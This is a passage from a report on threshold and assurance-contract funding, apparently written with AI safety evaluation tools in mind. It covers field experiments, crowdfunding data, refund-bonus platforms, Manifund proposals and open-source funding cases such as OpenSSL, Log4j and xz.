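Economists have tested threshold funding outside the laboratory by mailing fundraising letters with different terms to randomly chosen groups of households. Unlike students in a laboratory, who are told exactly what a successful project will pay them, these households were asked for their own money and had to judge for themselves what the project was worth.

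### Seed money and refunds in a university campaign

For *The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving* (2002), List and Lucking-Reiley wrote to 3,000 households in central Florida on behalf of a university's new environmental policy center. All the households had incomes above $70,000 and had given to charity before. The economists randomly divided them into six groups of 500 and asked each group to help buy a $3,000 computer.

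The center already had 10%, 33% or 67% of the price as seed money, which an organizer raises before the public campaign begins. It promised half the groups a refund if donations fell short, and told the other half that in that case it would spend the money on other operating costs.

| Seed money | Still needed | Given without a refund offer | Given with a refund offer | Households that gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
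| $300 | $2,700 | $202 | $379 | 3.7% |
| $1,000 | $2,000 | $805 | $863 | 6.4% |
| $2,000 | $1,000 | $1,485 | $1,775 | 8.2% |

Seed money affected giving far more than the refund did. The groups with $2,000 in seed money gave 5.6 times as much as the groups with $300. More people gave, and the average gift rose from about $15 to $40.

The refund offer increased total giving by 21%. Donors tended to give more, but the offer did not attract more of them. It also did not determine whether any group got its computer. The two groups with the most seed money reached their target, and the other four missed theirs by more than $1,000.

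The effect may have been small partly because the center would still put unrefunded donations to some use, whereas in most laboratory experiments a contribution to a failed project is lost. Donors to an established safety nonprofit would probably be in the same position as the Florida donors, so a refund might not matter much to them either.

Refunds also cost the center money. It had to return the checks from two of the three groups with a refund offer, so it kept $1,775 from those three groups, compared with $2,492 from the three groups without the offer. An organizer who doubts that a campaign will reach its target may raise more by not offering refunds, although if the campaign falls short, donors will have paid for something other than what they wanted.

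It is less clear why seed money worked. In Florida, it had a large effect with or without a refund. This conflicts with the theory that seed money works by ruling out the equilibrium in which nobody gives because everyone expects the campaign to fail. A refund should rule that out too, so adding seed money should make little difference. List and Lucking-Reiley suggest that donors may have taken seed money as a sign of the charity's quality. If so, seed money for an evaluation suite would be more persuasive coming from a funder known for judging such projects well.

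An extra $1,700 of seed money brought in about $1,340 more from the public, so it did not pay for itself. The extra seed money could still be a good deal for a patron who would otherwise have bought the whole computer.

The campaign lost more than $1,000 after paying for the mailing list, printing, postage and labor. It still did much better than an appeal that the same economists had mailed two weeks earlier to 3,000 other people on the list. That appeal, for a charity that helps veterans go to college, offered donors $2,400 in lottery prizes and raised $188. The cause or the wording apparently mattered much more than a refund.

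### Twelve campaigns that fell short

A larger experiment in Australia had worse results. *Impact of Rebates and Refunds on Contributions to Threshold Public Goods*, by Donazzan, Erkal and Koh, describes their work with Life Goes On, a small charity that ran a telephone counseling service for people affected by serious illness. In 2009, the researchers wrote to 24,000 households in the state of Victoria, in 12 groups of 2,000. Each group's target was $2,000, the cost of one training module for volunteers. Half the groups started with $1,000 in seed money.

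Some groups were also offered a refund, and others were offered both a refund and a proportional rebate of any surplus. The table combines the two groups that received each offer and rounds the sums to the nearest $10.

| Offer | Donors without seed money | Sum given | Donors with seed money | Sum given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refund or rebate | 11 | $330 | 33 | $870 |
| Refund | 14 | $580 | 36 | $1,180 |
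| Refund and rebate | 21 | $1,850 | 35 | $1,240 |

Only 150 households (0.63%) gave anything, and none of the 12 groups reached its target. The charity was not well known, and the letters went out during a financial crisis, a few months after severe bushfires had prompted people to donate.

Seed money again attracted more donors, but this time it did not increase the average gift. A refund on its own had no statistically significant effect. Where there was no seed money, the combination of a refund and a rebate raised the most, $1,850, but five people gave $1,550 of it, in gifts of $150 to $500. Donazzan and colleagues doubt that this was chance, because nobody who received a different offer gave more than $100. Still, five donors out of 4,000 households are not much evidence for a rebate.

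When the charity told donors that the campaigns had failed, two offered to give the full threshold amount. Donors who expect such an offer may hold back, but these two might never have made one if the charity had not set a target and reported missing it.

### A refund bonus for hayfields

Organizers have used thresholds for environmental projects too. Donazzan and colleagues give the example of GreenChoice, a program run by the New York power company Niagara Mohawk. Another environmental campaign provided an early field test of the refund bonus.

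The campaign was for the bobolink, a grassland bird that nests in hayfields in the northeastern United States. Farmers want to cut their hay while the birds are nesting, so somebody has to pay them to wait. The birds need a field of at least ten acres, according to an early draft of the study, *Supporting Private Provision of Ecosystem Services through Contracts*. Half the money would therefore not protect half the birds. Partial funding achieves less for a hayfield, as it does for a dike, than for an evaluation suite.

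*Supporting Private Provision of Ecosystem Services Through Assurance Contracts in Environmental Markets* (Liu, Li and Swallow, 2020) reports on a field experiment from 2014. The researchers mailed 2,000 letters to residents of Jamestown and Aquidneck Island in Rhode Island, but about a quarter were undeliverable. Everyone who gave would get a refund if the campaign failed. In three of the five versions of the letter, people who gave at least a stated minimum would also get a bonus.

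| Version | Suggested minimum gift | Bonus if the campaign failed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $40 | None |
| 2 | $60 | None |
| 3 | $40 | $20 |
| 4 | $40 | $40 |
| 5 | $60 | $40 |

These bonuses were worth 50% to 100% of the minimum gift, compared with 20% of a pledge in the main experiment with Purdue students.

Altogether, 66 residents gave $4,377, or about $66 each. Each version averaged only 13 donors, too few for a reliable comparison. Liu and colleagues found no significant effect of the bonus on whether people gave. A $20 bonus seemed to increase gifts from new donors and reduce gifts from past donors, while a $40 bonus generally reduced gifts. Their earlier laboratory experiment gave much clearer results. In one comparison, a bonus raised the success rate from 53% to 77%.

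The trial's organizers found it hard to estimate how many people would give, and so how much they might owe in bonuses. The offer also surprised some donors, since charities do not normally pay people when a project fails. Liu and colleagues suggest describing the bonus as a patron's way of thanking people for trying. AI labs would probably find the idea less strange, because companies often agree to pay a fee if a merger falls through.

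### What Kickstarter campaigns raise

Crowdfunding sites offer far more data than these experiments, but nobody assigned the campaigns at random. According to Kickstarter's *Stats*, 41.4% of the roughly 622,000 campaigns that had ended by April 2024 reached their goal. The success rate has hardly changed since. EBSCO gives it as 41%, with 292,730 projects funded as of January 2026.

In the 2021 experiment on early bonuses, students' campaigns without a bonus had a similar success rate, 43.5%, but the failed ones came closer to their goals, raising 71% on average. On Kickstarter, 81% of failed campaigns raised no more than a fifth of their goal, including 15% that raised nothing, and fewer than 2% raised more than four-fifths.

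Refund bonuses may therefore help less in practice than they did in the laboratory. Every project in that experiment was worth funding, so projects failed only because people didn't coordinate. Many Kickstarter campaigns probably fail because few people want the product or hear about it, and a bonus would not make the product more attractive. Some others may fail because early visitors see no pledges and leave. Kickstarter's totals don't show how many campaigns failed for each reason. Near misses may also be rare because founders ask friends and relatives to cover the last few hundred dollars.

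Of the campaigns that had succeeded by April 2024, 66% raised less than $10,000. The next table, calculated from the same data, shows how many of all finished campaigns raised larger sums.

| Result | All categories | Technology | Journalism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 41.4% | 23.3% | 23.5% |
| Raised at least $20,000 | 8.2% | 12.5% | 3.8% |
| Raised at least $100,000 | 1.9% | 5.0% | 0.3% |
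| Raised at least $1 million | 0.13% | 0.42% | None |

More recent figures show the same gap between typical and exceptional campaigns. The *Q1 2026 Crowdfunding Report* (2026) by the marketing agency TCF covers 1,583 successful Kickstarter campaigns from that quarter. The average campaign raised $64,567, but the median was $7,060. Ten campaigns raised more than half of the money.

On Indiegogo, a rival site, TCF similarly found that 48 of 551 campaigns, or 8.7%, had raised more than $50,000, although over half were still running. One machine for making 3D-printer filament accounted for $36 million of the $64.7 million total.

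These sums partly reflect what founders asked for. Someone who needs $5,000 to print a comic will set a goal of $5,000, and reaching it does not show that backers would have refused to give more.

### Buying a product or paying for a public good

A more serious problem is that most Kickstarter backers are buying a product. Kickstarter's *A Year in Review* (2025) reports that the largest campaign in the site's history was for a printer, and that year's other highlights included a suitcase, board games and novels. People can't free ride on a product they have to buy, so these campaigns provide little evidence about public goods.

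Journalism may be the Kickstarter category closest to a public good, since many articles are free to read. Its campaigns succeed about as often as technology campaigns but raise much less. By April 2024, only 22 of about 6,400 journalism campaigns had raised $100,000 or more. The comparison is imperfect because some of those campaigns were selling magazines or subscriptions.

Civic and scientific crowdfunding come closer. On the British site Spacehive, people pay toward local projects such as parks, and on Experiment.com they pay for research. Anyone can walk in a park or read a published result, but backers may still have private reasons to give. A park is most useful to the people who live near it, and some backers of a research project may be friends of the scientist. An open evaluation suite has no local residents to draw on, but its regular users would suffer if it disappeared, so they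 may also have a private reason to give.

### Comparing funding rules

Some sites let campaigns keep whatever they raise, even if they miss their goal. Statista's *Kickstarter project funding success rate 2024* calls this keep-it-all funding, as opposed to Kickstarter's all-or-nothing rule. Comparing the success rates of the two kinds of campaign can be a misleading test of the assurance contract if founders choose the rule themselves.

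Founders who expect to fall short of the goal have good reason to choose keep-it-all, while those confident of reaching it give up little by choosing all-or-nothing. All-or-nothing campaigns could therefore succeed more often even if the rule had no effect on backers. The projects may also differ, since a musician with half the money can record a shorter album but a manufacturer may be unable to make anything. Comparing Kickstarter with a keep-it-all site does not solve the problem, because founders also choose which site to use.

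The Florida experiment avoided this problem by assigning the rule at random. Its refund offer was all-or-nothing, and its other offer was keep-it-all. Donors gave 21% more under all-or-nothing, but the center ended up with less money. The experiment had only six groups, which gave a few thousand dollars in total, so it isn't conclusive. For a public good, though, it is better evidence than a much larger set of campaigns whose founders chose their own rules.

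### Early pledges and founders' networks

Benjamin Franklin advised fundraisers to ask first the people they knew would give, then show a list of those donors to people they were unsure of. Cason and colleagues quote this advice and cite modern evidence for it. Ethan Mollick found in 2014 that a founder with ten times as many Facebook friends had twice the chance of success. Other researchers think social networks help mainly by producing early pledges.

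Popular founders may succeed partly because they are better at promotion or have better projects. Campaigns with strong early pledges might likewise have done well without them. TCF reports that the most successful Indiegogo campaigns in early 2026 all had an audience before they began, often because they were selling a new version of a popular game.

Support from the site may help too. In 2025, Kickstarter ran six themed calls for projects, which drew nearly 700 first-time founders and 800 returning ones. Kickstarter reports a success rate of close to 80%, about twice the usual figure. The calls gave projects extra attention, but they may also have attracted better-prepared founders.

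A founder's contacts can also tire of being asked for money. When someone asked Franklin for the names of generous people, he refused because he thought too many requests would make them unwilling to support his own projects. The maintainers of a safety tool would have the same problem if they had to return to the same few donors every year. A refund bonus for early pledges is partly an attempt to attract support that a well-connected founder could get without paying for it.

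### Delivery after funding

An assurance contract does not protect backers if the campaign succeeds but the organizer then fails to deliver. The Verge's *Kickstarter projects have ‘reasonable’ 9 percent failure rate, study finds* (2015) summarizes Mollick's survey of Kickstarter backers. About 9% of funded projects never delivered their rewards, and backers of those projects could expect a refund only 13% of the time.

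These figures are more than ten years old and mostly concern products. It is harder for a backer to tell whether an evaluation suite measures what its makers promised than whether a board game has arrived, and a poor suite would still count as delivered. Delay would also harm a safety tool more than most products, because an evaluation suite that comes a year late might be too easy for the latest models.

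An organizer could reduce this risk by holding the pledges in a separate account and releasing them in stages, as parts of the suite pass an outside review. This would require a reviewer all contributors trust, and perhaps a second refund rule for unspent money.

### Typical sums and the cost of safety tools

Arcadia asked for $50,000 to maintain Inspect Evals, seven times what the median successful Kickstarter campaign raised in early 2026. Its full staffing request was £360,000 a year, so the median successful campaign would have paid for less than a week of staffing. All the charities that Donazzan and colleagues consulted said donors dislike paying for ongoing expenses, which are most of what an existing suite needs.

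New tools would be even harder to fund this way. Epoch AI's pilot for one new benchmark cost $200,000, and fewer than 2% of Kickstarter campaigns raise even $100,000. The final computing for Ai2's 32-billion-parameter reference model cost about $2.75 million, far more than crowdfunding ordinarily raises. A small red-team dataset of attacks on chatbots might be cheap enough to crowdfund.

Mass mailing would not be a realistic alternative. With 10% seed money and a refund, the Florida campaign raised about 76 cents per letter. At that rate, an organizer with $5,000 who needed another $45,000 would have to send about 59,000 letters. The Florida letters cost roughly $1.80 each, so this would cost more than $100,000. If a patron put up two-thirds of the $50,000, about 4,700 letters would be enough, costing around $8,500. Both estimates assume that households would like an AI evaluation suite as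 much as a local environmental center, which seems unlikely. Email would be much cheaper, but most recipients will never have heard of the tool.

Safety researchers and their friends can give much more than a typical household. Two people gave $30,000 of the $50,000 that Arcadia sought. With gifts that large, a campaign needs perhaps five donors, who can talk to one another before pledging. Its prospects would depend more on whether those five agree that the tool is worth having than on what thousands of strangers do on Kickstarter.

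## Threshold funding tried on software and AI safety projects

A few organizers have used funding thresholds to pay for software or AI safety work. Accounts of most of these campaigns come from the people who ran them. The cases are not a representative sample, so they show how the rules work in practice but not how often campaigns succeed.

### Buying Blender's source code

Blender is a program for making 3D images and animation. The company behind it, Not a Number, let people download it for free but kept the source code private. According to Blender's official history, investors put about $5.5 million into the company before it closed in early 2002. Blender's creator, Ton Roosendaal, could not afford to buy the rights, but the investors agreed to release the code for €100,000. He set up a foundation to raise the money.

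The Free Blender campaign opened on July 18, 2002. *Blender Fund Raises EUR18,000 In Three Days*, by dpm, reported that people had pledged €18,025 and paid €9,946 after three days. A post on an openSUSE mailing list put the total at €88,000 after five weeks. Roosendaal's *Blender Foundation Newsletter* (2002) reported that payments reached €100,000 on September 7, after seven weeks. The foundation released the code on October 13.

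The foundation counted only money it had received. This was sensible, because an organizer who counts unpaid pledges can declare success and then be unable to pay the bill. After three days, barely half of the pledged money had arrived. On the day the campaign reached its target, a reader commenting on Green's *Blender Community Rescues Sources* (2002) noted that another €8,455 was pending, and a second reader suspected that most of it would never come.

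Free Blender had a threshold but was not quite an assurance contract. The terms that Webster (2002) quotes in *Blender Foundation Launches Campaign to Open Blender Source* set no deadline and mention no refund. Under those terms, the foundation would use the funds to keep campaigning, so donors risked losing their money if the total fell short. They may not have minded because the sums were small. Blender had about 250,000 registered users, so the whole price came to 40 cents per user.

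The purchase suited threshold funding for several reasons. The investors had named the price, so donors had no reason to think €90,000 would buy most of the code. Donors had already used the program and knew what it was worth to them. Free Software Magazine's *Impossible thing #4* argues that the existing user base made the campaign feasible. The foundation also released the code under a license that keeps it free permanently, so nobody had to buy it again. Upkeep was a separate expense, which Blender still asks its users to cover through donations.

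Donors could also get the code about a week before everyone else. This small private benefit may have encouraged some of them to give, but anyone willing to wait could get the code for free.

The foundation later used thresholds to fund films it had not yet made. It promised to start work on the first, *Elephants Dream*, once it had sold 1,000 DVDs in advance. These sales raised about €35,000 of a planned €120,000 budget. In 2014, a campaign for a feature film failed. With two days left, Roosendaal concluded in *Campaign wrap up* (2014) that there was not enough support and announced a pilot of 10 to 15 minutes instead.

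Making a shorter film was a reasonable response, but donors who expect a shorter film have less reason to help reach the full target. A campaign for 200 evaluations would have the same problem if it could go ahead with 190. Blender's source code did not have this problem, because there was no option to buy only half of it.

Other software projects have used Kickstarter. *The Economics of the Asteroid Deflection Problem*, a 2023 LessWrong essay by Yaseen Mowzer, mentions successful campaigns for Magit, a tool for programmers, and Krita, a painting program. It also mentions Akira, a design program whose campaign failed after raising 38% of its target.

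### Minimum funding on Manifund

Manifund uses a funding threshold for AI safety proposals. Each applicant states a minimum, a larger funding goal and a closing date. A pledge becomes a donation only if the project reaches its minimum, Manifund approves it and the applicant signs a grant agreement. Otherwise, Manifund returns the money. This is an ordinary assurance contract without a refund bonus, except that Manifund can veto a project that has raised enough.

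Arcadia's appeal for Inspect Evals, described earlier, raised the $50,000 it sought. Another proposal, Budigam's *TimeAlign v2*, had raised nothing with 36 days left before its January 2026 deadline. It sought money to build and maintain a toolkit that would evaluate small models on modest hardware and remove test questions they might have seen in training. The minimum was $22,000 and the goal was $46,000. With only the minimum, Budigam would roughly halve the hours of two freelance engineers and concentrate on the core tool.

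Maltby's *Validating Gains from Derivable Alignment* proposed a three-month test of a long prompt meant to improve how models reason about ethics. The project had a minimum of $5,000 and a goal of $49,000. It had also raised nothing with 28 days left before its February 2026 deadline. A single large gift could still have funded either project.

Maltby's funding minimum would not have given donors much assurance. The proposal budgets $21,500 for the smallest worthwhile version of the study, more than four times the minimum. According to the proposal, $5,000 to $10,000 would pay for some further testing, but not enough for statistical rigor. So donors could have reached the minimum and lost their right to a refund without funding a study that answered the question. Applicants have good reason to set a low minimum, because they might get nothing with a high one. Donors therefore need to check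 what the minimum will buy, which is easier to do with Budigam's proposal.

As on Kickstarter, a lack of pledges does not show that donors were waiting for one another. Maltby's early results relied on AI models as judges, and Maltby wrote that one effect "strains credibility." Some donors probably read the proposal and decided against it, as a funding campaign should allow.

In a later proposal on Manifund, Netan Mangal makes an argument closer to the four-lab example. Mangal points out that organizations using open-weight models each run much the same safety tests before deploying them. By this argument, they would save money by sharing the cost, but the proposal appeals to charitable donors instead of asking those organizations to pledge. Mangal asked for $13,400 to test 10 to 15 models and publish the results for everyone, with $10,000 for computing and grading and nothing for salary.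 The project had already received a $2,000 grant from BlueDot Impact, which trains people to work on AI safety.

These proposals are too few to estimate Manifund's success rate or to show whether one large donor decides most outcomes there, although the sums make this plausible. Some donors on the site are regrantors, who give away money provided by someone else. The researcher Neel Nanda gave Inspect Evals $20,000, which would have covered almost all of Budigam's minimum and is four times Maltby's. The threshold matters less to a donor who can give that much than to someone with $500 to give, who could lose it on a project that never gets properly started.

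### Small campaigns with a refund bonus

When Mowzer wrote the LessWrong essay, he knew of four real campaigns that had offered a refund bonus.

| Campaign | Sum | What people could see before the deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donation to the Center for Election Science | $300 from 20 people | Some information about pledges | Succeeded |
| Review of a book about writing | $20 each from ten people | Nothing | Failed with nine people |
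| Dark mode for the forecasting site Manifold | 2,500 in play money | All pledges | Failed, but the site added it anyway |
| House dinner in Berkeley | $700 | Nothing | Failed |

The sums are tiny, and none of the four campaigns was for AI safety. But the book review shows in some detail how a bonus can work out. Arjun Panickssery offered to write the review if ten people sent him $20 each, and to send each of them $25 if fewer than ten did. Nine people paid, so he owed them $45 in bonuses on top of their refunds. (Mowzer's essay gives the price as $25, but that was the amount Panickssery promised to send back.)

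Someone with no interest in the review was risking $20 to win $5, a good bet only if the campaign had more than an 80% chance of failing. Prices on a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome, implied a 90% chance of success. If the nine people trusted that estimate, most of them probably wanted the review.

Mowzer thinks the campaign would have succeeded if people could have seen that it needed one more pledge. That is likely, but a public total can also encourage people to wait. In the election campaign, the last three pledges came in the final half hour, much like the late rush in the experiments with students.

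The near miss also shows that an organizer can profit from secretly completing his own campaign. Panickssery could have paid the tenth $20 through a friend and kept $180 from the other nine pledgers instead of paying them $45. He would have been $225 better off, though he would have had to write the review. He did not do this, but pledgers on a larger campaign would want some protection against it. A contract among four named labs already has this protection because the organizer cannot pretend to be a lab.

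The dark mode campaign failed in a different way. Manifold's developers wanted the feature enough to build it without the money. Anyone who guessed this had no reason to pledge for the feature itself, just as a lab has little reason to pay for a suite that a foundation will fund anyway.

### Mowzer's own campaign

Mowzer then used a refund bonus to raise money for a website where others could run such campaigns. He put up the bonus himself and asked for $629, the price of a month of his time. He had first considered asking for $829, but a prediction market put the chance of raising that much at only about 30%. The estimate rose to 45% for $629.

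He received $2,172.67, according to his LessWrong profile. Much of it arrived after Marginal Revolution's *Towards a Platform for Dominant Assurance Contracts* (2023) recommended the campaign and told skeptics that they could make money by pledging if they expected it to fail. The campaign had free publicity from the mechanism's inventor and an audience likely to be interested in the mechanism, and an ordinary safety tool would have neither.

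The size of the surplus is also hard to explain with the theory. About 71% of the money was above the threshold. People kept giving after the campaign reached its target, when a new pledge could no longer affect whether it succeeded or earn a bonus. Mowzer wrote that he did not know why they continued. They may have wanted a better website, or just wanted to support the idea.

During the campaign, Mowzer told readers that they could not free ride, because the project would not happen if they did not pay. One commenter called this badly wrong, since no single pledge was likely to be decisive, but pledged $50 anyway. The commenter turned out to be right, because the campaign would have succeeded without any one small gift.

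### EnsureDone and Spartacus

The website, EnsureDone, opened in November 2023 with three projects. In *Update #2 to “Dominant Assurance Contract Platform”*, Mowzer (2023) said he would spend the next few months looking for customers. Organizers were to provide the bonus money themselves. He accepted only public goods, so that if someone added advertisements to a piece of software, anyone else could release a copy without them.

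One early campaign sought $1,000 for Make Sunsets to test whether adding sulfur to the atmosphere would reflect more sunlight. Marginal Revolution's *World's First Dominant Assurance Contract Platform* reported in January 2024 that the campaign had failed and its backers had received bonuses. The site still had only a few projects then, and the post said its design needed work. Mowzer had told LessWrong readers that he was unlikely to post there again. His profile still names EnsureDone as his platform but gives no results from it.

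Transaction costs were one difficulty. Mowzer estimated that they would take about 10% of the money, compared with 5% to 8% on ordinary crowdfunding sites, which charge only when a campaign succeeds. Payment companies mostly move money from buyers to sellers, and a refund bonus sends it the other way. He planned to pay these costs himself, but he could hardly have done so for large campaigns.

Spartacus.app had a broader aim. Jordan Braunstein and Tetra Jones applied separately to the blog Astral Codex Ten for money to start assurance contract platforms. They had agreed to work together by the time the blog announced that it was granting them $34,000. The announcement, reproduced on the wiki page *Jordan Braunstein*, describes Spartacus as a backup to EnsureDone. The grant was patronage, and it was more than 15 times what Mowzer had raised with a refund bonus.

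Spartacus was meant to handle promises to act as well as promises to pay, including political agreements that take effect once enough people join. It would also let people hide their identities until a campaign reached its threshold. This might appeal to AI labs, because a lab could pledge toward a suite of tests for deception and, if too few others joined, avoid revealing that its own tests were inadequate.

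johndebord (2026) announced Piecely, a new marketplace that offers refund bonuses to people who fund writing and other content. Backers can withdraw at any time, which makes it harder for creators to reach the target with their own money. But only people who paid can decrypt the finished work, so Piecely sells club goods.

### The suspicion that a bonus is a scam

The most popular comment on the Berkeley dinner campaign was that it was a scam, and the next was "Surely this is illegal?" Mowzer quotes both in his essay and admits that the offer can resemble gambling. A reader wrote that people did not understand refund bonuses and thought they were a scam, and Mowzer agreed that this was the main problem.

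He proposed that organizers describe the bonus as thanks for supporting a project they are sorry they could not deliver, not as a chance to win $5. He also thought that a visible list of pledges would make a campaign look more honest. Another reader suggested calling the payment "refund compensation," because it makes up for time spent on something that never happened, and Mowzer liked this. The researchers who ran the hayfield campaign in Rhode Island reached a similar conclusion about wording, but neither they nor Mowzer tested whether it would help.

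The offer's legality would remain unclear even with better wording. One commenter asked whether a refund bonus might count as a security, like a share in a company, which would subject it to much stricter rules. US courts decide this with the Howey test, by asking whether people invest money in a common enterprise and expect a profit from the efforts of others.

Mowzer argued that a refund bonus does not meet the last part of the test, because the organizer does the work only if the campaign succeeds and pledgers profit only if it fails, so their profit doesn't come from anyone's work. The commenter replied that someone who pledges hoping the campaign will fail is arguably profiting from the organizer's effort in setting up the contract. Another participant thought refund bonuses were probably legal if organizers took enough precautions, but that the burden of these precautions was the main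 reason no large crowdfunding site had adopted the bonuses. Mowzer's explanation was that people who produce public goods have never heard of the idea.

Even a platform with no bonus has to earn people's trust. According to a Manifund proposal for a very simple assurance-contract site, the site must not look like an attempt to steal passwords. At first, it would not handle money and would just notify everyone at the same moment once enough people had agreed to act.

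### Companies sharing a maintainer's pay

All these campaigns raised money once, but existing tools need money every year. In *Crowd Hiring* (2018), Kyle Mitchell sketched a way to repeat an assurance contract every quarter, with companies as the contributors.

A maintainer would offer a number of hours a week on an open-source project for the next quarter and state a minimum monthly price. Each company would commit to pay up to a maximum, and would place a file on its website to prove the commitment was real. Thirty days before the quarter began, the platform would add up the commitments. If they reached the minimum, the companies would share the cost in proportion to what they had offered, paying no more than 150% of the minimum in total. The maintainer would first bring the project up to a published standard, then spend the remaining hours on upkeep or new features.

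Suppose the maintainers of Inspect Evals had used this system in 2025, when they needed £90,000 a quarter, or £30,000 a month. If four labs had each offered £15,000 a month, the total of £60,000 would have exceeded the £45,000 limit, so each lab would have paid £11,250. The maintainers would have received £15,000 a month more than they needed, which Mitchell sees as a way to correct the price when they ask for too little.

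But any two of those labs could have withdrawn without stopping the work, since the other two would still have offered £30,000 between them. A lab that noticed this would have been tempted to offer nothing the next quarter. Mitchell's plan would ban companies that break a commitment but could do nothing about those that never make one.

Mitchell saw other drawbacks. Handling contracts and invoices for many small contributors would be a lot of work, and everyone would have to repeat it every three months. Maintainers would also have to publish their asking price. He had not decided whether companies should pay in advance or keep part of the money until the work was done. He expected that companies and maintainers who came to trust each other might sign longer contracts and stop using the platform.

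## What happened to open source that depended on donors

Open-source software is the closest precedent for open safety tools. Anyone may use, inspect and modify it, many of its users compete with one another, and someone has to maintain it after the first release. Mitchell had such software in mind when he designed his scheme for sharing the cost of a maintainer's pay. Much open-source software has relied on gifts and unpaid work for decades, and a few well-known failures show which problems a shortage of money does and doesn't cause.

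### OpenSSL before Heartbleed

OpenSSL is a code library that encrypts traffic between websites and their visitors. On April 7, 2014, the public learned about Heartbleed, a flaw that let attackers steal passwords and private keys from servers that used the library. *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (Walden, 2020) cites an estimate that 24% to 55% of popular encrypted websites were vulnerable.

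The foundation that raised money for OpenSSL received only about $2,000 a year in donations. ACM Queue calculated that this would buy about 20 hours of a good programmer's time to maintain more than half a million lines of code. But Steve Marquess, who handled the foundation's money, wrote in an April 2014 post (reproduced by Zeus News) that most of its revenue came from commercial contracts. Vinyl Cache's *Raking in the dough on Free and Open Source Software* puts the total at about €700,000 for the previous year.

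With few exceptions, these customers paid for something specific, such as a new feature or a government certification. They did not pay for code review, releases or general security work. OpenSSL was also short of qualified people. The foundation charged $250 an hour and had about $100,000 in signed contracts that nobody was free to work on. Marquess counted one full-time team member, Stephen Henson, and thought the project needed at least six. Walden says the project had no full-time members, perhaps because Henson lived on contract work. The backlog of unresolved issues had reached almost 1,500.

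More money would have paid for more review, but that review might not have caught Heartbleed. A developer with a good record wrote the faulty code, and the OpenSSL team checked it. Large companies and government agencies that relied on OpenSSL had far more resources, but they also missed the flaw, and two years passed before Google found it. A lack of money made such a mistake more likely to survive, but it wasn't the only reason this one did.

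In the week after the news broke, the foundation received about 200 donations, mostly of $5 or $10, totaling roughly $9,000. That would pay for 36 hours of work at its usual rate. Marquess thought it unrealistic to expect even thousands of individuals to support OpenSSL, and wanted the companies and governments that used it to pay.

### Log4j and xz

Log4j is a free library that Java programs use to record what they do. In December 2021, its maintainers disclosed a flaw that let an attacker take over a computer by getting it to record a specially written line of text. The maintainers were volunteers at the Apache Software Foundation, and in 2013 they had accepted the feature that caused the flaw. A US government review board concluded in 2022 that a security review could have found the flaw in 2013, but that the volunteers lacked the resources for one.

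Money might therefore have prevented the Log4j flaw, but it would have done less to limit the damage afterward. The volunteers released a fix quickly, but many companies did not know which of their products contained Log4j, and paying the maintainers more would not have changed that.

Most Linux systems include xz, a tool for compressing files. Lasse Collin had maintained it for years, largely alone and without pay, when someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing useful work in 2021. Other accounts, probably fake, then complained about slow progress and pressed Collin to share control. Jia Tan became a maintainer and in early 2024 added a hidden backdoor that could have given an attacker access to a great many servers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it that March after noticing that remote logins were taking about half a second too long.

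A paid colleague might have made Collin harder to pressure. But a donor funding that position might well have hired Jia Tan, who had the best record of recent work on the project. A funding threshold does not reduce the risk of hiring a hostile maintainer, which matters for evaluation suites because such a maintainer could alter a test so that a dangerous model passes.

### The appeal for libp2p

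Libp2p is a collection of networking software that lets computers find and talk to one another without a central server. Ethereum and many other blockchains depend on it. Shipyard, which maintained two of the main versions, announced in its *2025 libp2p maintenance update* (2025) that it would stop on September 30, 2025, because it could no longer find the people and money. It asked organizations that relied on libp2p to get in touch if they wanted to support the software. Shipyard had already appealed for $3 million in community contributions for 2024, on top of support from Protocol Labs, which created libp2p.

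The Ethereum Foundation took up the case the following winter. Romanutti (2026), in *This Is Fine (Until the Grant Runs Out)*, writes that everyone depends on shared infrastructure like libp2p, but nobody wants to risk a competitive disadvantage by being the one to fund it. The four labs in the evaluation-suite example are in much the same position.

Cayman Nava, a developer who worked on Ethereum, gave a different reason in a post that Blockworks quoted. Nava said that Ethereum teams appreciated the software but did not care to fund it because they had "an irreconcilable difference in priorities" with the libp2p project. The teams wanted the existing product to keep working, while the project had larger ambitions. If Nava was right, some of the users who refused to pay were honest holdouts, and a contract limited to upkeep might have attracted more of them than a general appeal.

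libp2p also had donors. The project's 2025 annual report lists $3.3 million in grants over 2024 and 2025. One was meant to pay for the two versions from July to December 2025, but it ended after two months because of a disagreement about how maintenance would continue. The fund behind that grant had also paid someone to draw up a fundraising plan earlier that year. Shipyard's withdrawal therefore involved a dispute as well as a shortage of money.

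The software survived. Companies that use libp2p assign engineers to several other versions, and community maintainers were to take over the two that Shipyard gave up. Blockworks' *Ethereum’s peer-to-peer backbone faces open-source funding gap* warned that the change could slow repairs, since Shipyard's staff would take their knowledge with them.

### What the money after Heartbleed bought

Large companies responded to Heartbleed within weeks. According to LXer, Google, Facebook, Microsoft, Intel, IBM, Cisco and Amazon each agreed to give $300,000 over three years, or $700,000 a year in total. The money went to the Core Infrastructure Initiative, a new fund at the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source projects. The Linux Foundation's *Announcing Rapid Progress on Core Infrastructure Initiative* lists the fund's first choices as OpenSSL and an outside audit of it, the remote-login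 program OpenSSH, and NTP, which keeps computer clocks accurate.

OpenSSL changed a great deal. The initiative paid for two full-time developers, and donations paid for two more. Walden compared the project before and after, using records up to the end of 2019.

| Measure | Before Heartbleed | After Heartbleed |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the code per month | 46 | 169 |
| Contributors per month | 7 | 21 |
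| Vulnerabilities reported per year | 4 | 30 in 2014–2016, then 7 |
| Average severity of those vulnerabilities, out of 10 | 5.6 | 5.3 in 2014–2016, then 4.2 |
| Automated tests of individual parts | 42 | 152 |

The jump in reported vulnerabilities was a good sign, because people were finding old mistakes. Only five of the 91 vulnerabilities reported from 2014 to 2016 were in code written after Heartbleed. The team simplified the code, required a second person to approve every change, and published rules for handling security problems. Most of these improvements lasted.

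Walden's figures cannot separate the effect of the money from the effect of the attention. Heartbleed also brought OpenSSL hundreds of new contributors, and Google later tested the code automatically for free. The study covers only OpenSSL, so it has no comparison with a similar project that got attention but no money. Still, some of the change must have come from having four people work full time on a library that previously had one full-time worker or none.

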